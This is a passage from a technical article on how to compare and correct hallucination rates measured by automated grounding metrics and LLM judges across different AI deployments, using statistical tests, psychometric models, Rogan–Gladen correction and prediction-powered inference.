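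A fixed threshold also makes it easier to refuse a release. Once thresholds are negotiable, every team has an incentive to claim that its documents are unusually difficult or that the judge scores its product unfairly. B's team would be right, since 70% of B's flags are false alarms, and the company could confirm this by having someone read a hundred flagged answers. The same check would make the metric look reliable for C, because most of C's flags are correct. Someone would have to read the answers that the metric passed to discover that about 6% of them are hallucinated in C, compared with 1% in A. A company that grants exceptions should therefore ask for labels on both flagged and unflagged answers, including for products that aren't asking for an exception.

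The strongest argument for a common gate is that it usually catches large regressions, even though the metric's error rates are very different in A and C. If the true share of hallucinated answers doubled in A, the flagged rate would rise to 9.8%, and a 6% gate with 300 answers would block the release about 99% of the time. If it doubled in C, the flagged rate would be 8.8%, and the gate would block the release about 95% of the time. The common gate is therefore a reasonable way to detect serious failures, provided the company doesn't treat a pass as proof that two products are equally safe.

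Checks that don't rely on a judge's opinion also work across products. Software can use the same test for a legal tool and a shopping tool to check whether an answer has a citation and whether the cited document exists. These checks don't establish that the document supports the claim.

For smaller changes, a company can compare every product with its own previous version instead of a shared threshold. Intercom, which makes a customer-service assistant, tests every change against its production baseline, according to a customer story from Anthropic. If the judge is the same and the questions are similar, a high but stable false-alarm rate affects both versions about equally and mostly cancels out. B could then release improvements that the 6% limit would block.

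The sizes of the changes still aren't comparable between products, because the same real change moves the flagged rate twice as far in A as in C. A rule that compares each release only with the previous one also allows a slow decline. If each release may be up to one point worse than the last, the flagged rate could rise almost ten points over ten releases without any of them failing, so the company should also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

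## How can comparability be tested and scores corrected?

B's developers could show that most of their flags were false alarms by having someone read a hundred of them. Comparing deployments properly takes the same kind of work on a larger scale, because only human labels can separate a metric's errors from a model's.

### One labelling guide for every deployment

The team should first write a single labelling guide. It has to define whether a claim the source doesn't mention counts as a hallucination, which inferences are acceptable and how to label refusals. Otherwise the labels will differ for the same reasons the metrics do. People should then label a random sample of answers from each deployment without seeing the metric's results.

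Annotators need to see the whole context, not just the evidence the metric found. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, ran into this problem while auditing four language models that recommended films, toys and local businesses. A recommendation counted as a hallucination if the catalogue had no such item. In an early round of labelling, the annotator chose among possible matches supplied by the software being tested and never saw the ones it had overlooked, so the software appeared to have missed nothing. Ravikumar discarded those labels and used a broader search for the next round.

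The judge that Ravikumar finally adopted, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was wrong about 2% of the labelled films, 8% of the businesses and 22% of the toys. The labelling rule was the same for all three, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. An overall error rate combines missed hallucinations with false alarms, so a team has to examine the two separately.

### A regression test

A logistic regression can do this for two deployments at once:

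logit P(flag) = β₀ + β₁H + β₂G + β₃HG

The logit of a probability P is its log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). H is 1 if people labelled the answer hallucinated and 0 if they labelled it grounded. G is 0 for the first deployment and 1 for the second. The four coefficients combine as follows.

| Type of answer | Log-odds of a flag |
|---|---|
| Grounded, first deployment | β₀ |
| Hallucinated, first deployment | β₀ + β₁ |
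| Grounded, second deployment | β₀ + β₂ |
| Hallucinated, second deployment | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ |

If β₂ isn't zero, the metric raises false alarms at different rates in the two deployments, so its specificity differs. Its sensitivity differs if β₂ + β₃ isn't zero. The invented deployments show why β₃ alone doesn't give the change in sensitivity.

| | β₂ | β₃ | β₂ + β₃ | Specificity | Sensitivity |
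|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B compared with A | 1.69 | −1.69 | 0 | 0.90 instead of 0.98 | 0.80 in both |
| C compared with A | −0.70 | −1.09 | −1.79 | 0.99 instead of 0.98 | 0.40 instead of 0.80 |

B's β₃ is large only because it cancels β₂. If β₃ were zero and β₂ positive, the metric would be stricter on every kind of answer in the second deployment, so it would catch more hallucinations and raise more false alarms.

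The test comes from educational measurement. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) describes the original version, which Swaminathan and Rogers proposed in 1990 and which uses an estimate of the pupil's ability in place of H. The analyst fits the regression with and without β₂ and β₃, and a likelihood-ratio test shows whether leaving them out makes the fit significantly worse. An older method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, averages the difference between groups over all levels of ability. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) explains that this older test isn't designed to detect differences that vary with ability. If applied to grounding, it could miss a metric that was stricter with hallucinated answers in one deployment but more lenient with grounded ones.

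With only H and G, the regression contains no more information than the two sensitivities and two specificities. Adding other variables, such as the number of claims in an answer, makes it more useful. If β₂ then falls to about zero, longer answers probably explain the extra false alarms. The displayed rates still aren't comparable, but the team knows what to fix.

The calculation can fail on small samples. If the metric raises no false alarms among the labelled answers from one deployment, the estimated log-odds of a false alarm go to minus infinity. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied a similar test to a safety benchmark with few models and added a ridge penalty, which pulls extreme coefficients towards zero.

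A large sample, by contrast, can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Cichrová and colleagues describe an Educational Testing Service convention in which the group coefficient is multiplied by 2.35 and the result counts as negligible below 1 and large from 1.5 upwards. By that rule, a rise in false alarms from 2% to 3.7% of grounded answers is about the smallest that counts as large. The rule was meant for exam questions, where the same coefficient could lower a pupil's chance of a right answer from 50% to 35%. For a dashboard, it makes more sense to compare the change in percentage points with the gap the company wants to interpret.

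### How many answers to label

Sensitivity is the expensive part, because only hallucinated answers provide information about it. Suppose the team expects a sensitivity of 0.80 and wants a 95% margin of error of 0.08. The number of hallucinated answers it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.08² ≈ 96

If 5% of answers are hallucinated, finding 96 hallucinated answers means labelling about 1,900 random answers. At 1%, it means labelling 9,600. Estimating specificity takes almost no extra labelling, since the sample of 1,900 would include about 1,800 grounded answers, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.98 to within 0.6 percentage points.

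Comparing two deployments takes more labeled answers. With 96 hallucinated answers from each, the margin of error for the difference between two sensitivities of 0.80 is about 0.11. A team that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 would need about 290 hallucinated answers from each deployment, which means labeling about 5,800 random answers from each if 5% are hallucinated. Few companies will label that many, so when a test finds no significant difference, the reason will often be that the sample was too small. The team should decide beforehand how large a difference it can tolerate, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

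### Sampling the flagged answers more heavily

A team can find hallucinations faster through stratified sampling, labelling a larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones, because most hallucinations are flagged. In A, the metric flags 590 of 10,000 answers, and 400 of those are hallucinated. Another 100 hallucinations are among the 9,410 unflagged answers. The team might label 200 flagged answers and 400 unflagged ones.

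| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled | 200 | 400 |
| Hallucinations found, on average | 136 | 4 |
| Answers that each label represents | 590 / 200 = 2.95 | 9,410 / 400 = 23.5 |
| Estimated hallucinations in the deployment | 401 | 94 |

Without weights, the metric's sensitivity appears to be 97% (136 of 140). With weights, it is 81% (401 of 495), close to the true 80%. In Ravikumar's audit, 36% of the stratified sample of 201 recommendations weren't in the catalogue, but the figure fell to 21% after reweighting to match the full set of 1,200.

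This reduces labelling less than it seems to, because the estimated sensitivity depends heavily on the four hallucinations found among the unflagged answers. If the labellers found eight, the estimate would fall to 68%, and if they found two, it would rise to 90%. It helps to run a second, different metric, label more of the answers that only the second one flags, and weight that group as well.

### Several metrics on the same answers

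Multi-group factor analysis needs less labelling. The team scores every answer with several metrics, treats the metrics as items, and checks the levels of invariance in turn. A one-factor model needs at least four metrics, because with three it fits each deployment perfectly whatever the data.

A model with equal intercepts can fit acceptably overall and still fail the test if setting the intercepts equal worsens the fit too much. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared simulated questionnaire answers from men and women. Its equal-intercept model had a comparative fit index of 0.932, above the conventional minimum, but setting the intercepts equal had lowered the index by 0.021, about twice the usual limit. With grounding metrics, the next step would be to free one intercept at a time to find which metric caused the drop.

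A serious weakness of the method is that the factor reflects whatever the metrics have in common. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models a panel of judges and states explicitly that the hidden variable is the preference they share, with truth labels used only afterwards as a check. Suppose four judges all tend to miss unmentioned claims, and C's hallucinations are mostly of that kind. The judges would agree with one another, the loadings and intercepts could match across deployments, and the test would pass even though every judge missed 60% of C's hallucinations.

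High internal consistency doesn't rule this out. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' answers to a personality questionnaire had a good Cronbach's alpha but fit the expected factor structure very poorly.

The metrics should be of different types, such as an entailment classifier and judges from several developers, and the statistical model should allow extra correlation between metrics that share a judge. Kearns accounted for the influence of model size on benchmark scores by including size explicitly in the statistical model, and answer length could be included here in the same way. The best precaution is to add human labels for some of the answers, which makes the method more expensive but connects the factor to groundedness.

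### Rasch and item-response models of judges

Other models from educational testing describe the judges themselves. In a many-facet Rasch model, the log-odds of a judge choosing grade k over the grade below it are

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the level of the property in the text, δ is the difficulty of the question or criterion, α is the judge's severity and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching grade k. Once the analyst has estimated α, they can place two judges of different severity on one scale.

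*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the model to nine language models that answered ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. Thousands of people had already rated the comments, so Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from those human ratings and estimated only how the language models used the scale. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did.

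However, a single severity figure for each model wasn't enough. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. They also added a term for each combination of model and the group a comment targeted, and 82 of those 126 were significant. Every model had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than its general severity would predict. A company could test a grounding judge in the same way, with a term for each combination of judge and deployment. A significant term would mean that the judge was stricter or more lenient in that deployment than it was overall.

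The study also found that the thresholds τₖ were out of order on the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation, so a higher grade didn't consistently require a more hateful comment. The models still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. A company that uses a five-point groundedness scale should therefore check the thresholds as well as the agreement, and merge grades whose thresholds are out of order.

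Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested criteria closer to grounding. They gave seven judges the same prompt in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their graded response model is

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

where a is how sharply the grades respond to quality under one version of the prompt, and bₖ is the quality at which grade k or higher becomes more likely than not. From this they estimated reliability, the share of variation in the estimated θ that reflects real differences between texts. They treat 0.70 as the minimum.

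| Judge | Factual consistency of news summaries | Groundedness of dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Four of the seven judges fall short on factual consistency, although every judge reached at least 0.81 on the same summaries' relevance, fluency and coherence. This may be because most of the summaries were consistent, leaving little real variation to detect. All seven judges only just pass on groundedness. More detailed instructions made some judges steadier across the four versions, but not more reliable. Also asking GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning reduced the reliability of its groundedness grades to 0.49.

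These figures describe only how consistently a judge measures something, so a judge could reach 0.90 by consistently measuring good writing. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared judges with people more directly by fitting one Rasch model to human ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to ratings by 17 small open models. They then measured how far each summary's actual ratings were from the fitted model's predictions. A large gap means the raters were erratic on that summary, even after allowing for their severity.

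People and models gave erratic ratings on different criteria and different summaries. For the models, 75% of the summaries were harder than the median case on factual consistency and 35% were on coherence. For people, the figures were 51% and 57%. In a second comparison, between the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but estimates of difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.09. A correction for severity would therefore probably leave more error in scores for factual consistency, the criterion nearest to groundedness, than in scores for coherence. None of the judges had more than 14 billion parameters, and a frontier model might do better.

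All these models need overlapping data, meaning that the judges have to score some of the same answers, such as an anchor set. If one judge scores only the legal tool and another scores only the housing assistant, a low average could mean strict judging or poor answers, and no analysis can separate the two.

### Correcting the hallucination rate

Once a team knows Se and Sp, it can work backwards from the flagged rate p to the prevalence π. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

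π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the three deployments, it gives

- A: (0.059 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 5%
- B: (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 5%
- C: (0.049 − 0.01) / 0.39 = 10%

This recovers the true rates, and C is now clearly the worst. But dividing by a small number magnifies any error in p, by a factor of 1 / 0.78 = 1.3 for A and 1 / 0.39 = 2.6 for C. If C's flagged rate comes from 1,000 answers, its margin of error is 1.3 percentage points, which the correction increases to 3.4.

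That assumes the team knows Se and Sp exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in both. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of answers the metric scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of grounded and hallucinated answers that people labelled. Scoring more answers shrinks only the first term, so after a point only more labels will help.

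With too few labels, the correction can produce an impossible estimate. Ravikumar had labels for only three recommendations that weren't in the film catalogue, and the correction gave three of the four models a negative hallucination rate. For toys, which had more labels, the corrected rates were a plausible 44% to 65%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points, and set any negative estimate to zero. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments, because comments on the same paper aren't independent. A company could resample whole conversations or source documents for the same reason.

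Correcting every deployment with Se and Sp values measured in only one can make the estimates worse. Applying A's values gives corrected rates of 14.7% for B and 3.7% for C, both further from the true rates than the uncorrected 13.5% and 4.9%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered exam questions correctly. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

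| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |

In biology, the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Using the same error rates for both models turned a small lead into a large deficit, and the 95% interval, from −49 to −19, did not reflect this error. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model was better. In maths, the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, but sharing error rates still produced a clear lead for the wrong one. A non-significant difference is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates, especially when two systems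 are nearly tied.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids estimating Se and Sp. Prediction-powered inference takes the metric's flagged rate and subtracts the average error that the metric made on a labelled sample:

π = p − average of (flag − human label)

In C, the metric flags 4.9% of answers and people mark 10% of the labelled sample, so the average error is −5.1 percentage points and the corrected rate is 10%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

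π = human rate + λ(p − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the metric is. If the metric is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is just the human rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the labelled answers are a random sample from the same population, even the simple version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

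The next table applies their variance formulas to A, B and C. The metric scores 10,000 answers in each deployment, and people label another 1,000 chosen at random. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| PPI++ | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

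In B and C, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is much worse than one based on the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot responses. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

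Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labels are old. Suppose C's prevalence doubles to 20% after people have labelled the sample, while Se and Sp stay the same. The flagged rate rises to 8.8%. Prediction-powered inference adds the old correction of 5.1 points and gives 13.9%, whereas Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, while Chen and colleagues prefer prediction-powered inference because it is more precise. The two recommendations don't really conflict. A company with fresh random labels from a deployment should use PPI++. If it has to reuse last quarter's labels, Rogan–Gladen is safer, provided that neither the judge nor the kinds of error have changed.

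Neither method can correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

Because of these failures, Fiedler recommends that reports say whether a published rate is corrected, by which method, and with how many labels from which system. They should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the labels and the test answers. A report comparing two systems should include the difference in judge quality between them, with its own confidence interval. If that difference is large or the judge is weak, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim, and warns against picking whichever method gives the most favourable number.

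### Thresholds for each deployment

The same labelled samples can replace a company-wide threshold. For a filter that blocks single answers, the team tries several cut-offs on labelled answers from its own product and adds up the cost of the errors. If M is the cost of a missed hallucination and B is the cost of blocking a sound answer, the expected cost per answer is

M·π·(1 − Se) + B·(1 − π)·(1 − Sp)

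In this example, M is £200 and B is £2 for the pension assistant, while M is £2 and B is £1 for the recipe assistant. We assume that 5% of each product's answers are hallucinated and that the metric has the same error rates in both, which is unusual. The costs are for 10,000 answers.

| Cut-off | Se | Sp | Pension assistant | Recipe assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.80 | £8,800 | £1,950 |
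| Medium | 0.80 | 0.95 | £20,950 | £675 |
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.99 | £50,190 | £595 |
| No filter | 0 | 1 | £100,000 | £1,000 |

The strict filter is by far the best for pensions, but for recipes it is worse than having no filter. Godbole and Jia's results suggest that a cut-off chosen this way may give a poor estimate of the overall hallucination rate, so a team may need one cut-off for blocking and another for reporting.

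To set a release gate, the company decides what true hallucination rate it can accept in each product, then uses the earlier formula for p to convert that to a flagged rate. If 5% is acceptable in every product, the flagged-rate limits are 5.9% for A, 13.5% for B and 3.0% for C. C would fail with its current flagged rate of 4.9%, while A and B would be exactly at their limits. The gate should also allow for sampling error, for example by blocking a release unless the whole confidence interval is below the limit.

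Some limits on the hallucination rate are too low to check. If a wrong answer costs £200 and the company will accept an average of 10p of harm per answer, the true rate can't exceed 0.05%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below this limit, the company would need people to label about 6,000 answers and find no hallucinations. A product with such high stakes needs other protection, such as a person who checks each answer before it goes out.

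### What correction can't repair

Even a perfect correction doesn't reconcile different definitions. A contradiction-only rate and a strict rate would still measure different things, so the only remedy is to label and score the answers again under a common rule.

If a new judge ranks answers in a different order, the scores of individual answers also cannot be corrected, as Zhang and Yang prove within their model of a judge. A team can still correct the overall hallucination rate if it measures the new judge's sensitivity and specificity.

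Even the overall rate of ungrounded answers cannot be recovered when a judge cannot distinguish them from grounded ones. A judge that flags 5% of answers regardless of whether they are grounded has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.95. The flagged rate is then 5% whatever the true rate is, and the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero.

All these corrections also treat the human labels as correct. Suppose two deployments, A and B, both have a true hallucination rate of 5%. B's labellers make no mistakes, while A's catch every hallucination but wrongly mark 5% of the grounded answers as hallucinated. A's corrected rate would be 9.8%, and a larger sample would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. Written guidance reduces this risk but does not remove it, since members of a team can agree with each other and still interpret the guide differently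 from another team. The two teams could each label a hundred of the other's answers, which would show whether the difference comes from the assistants or the labellers.
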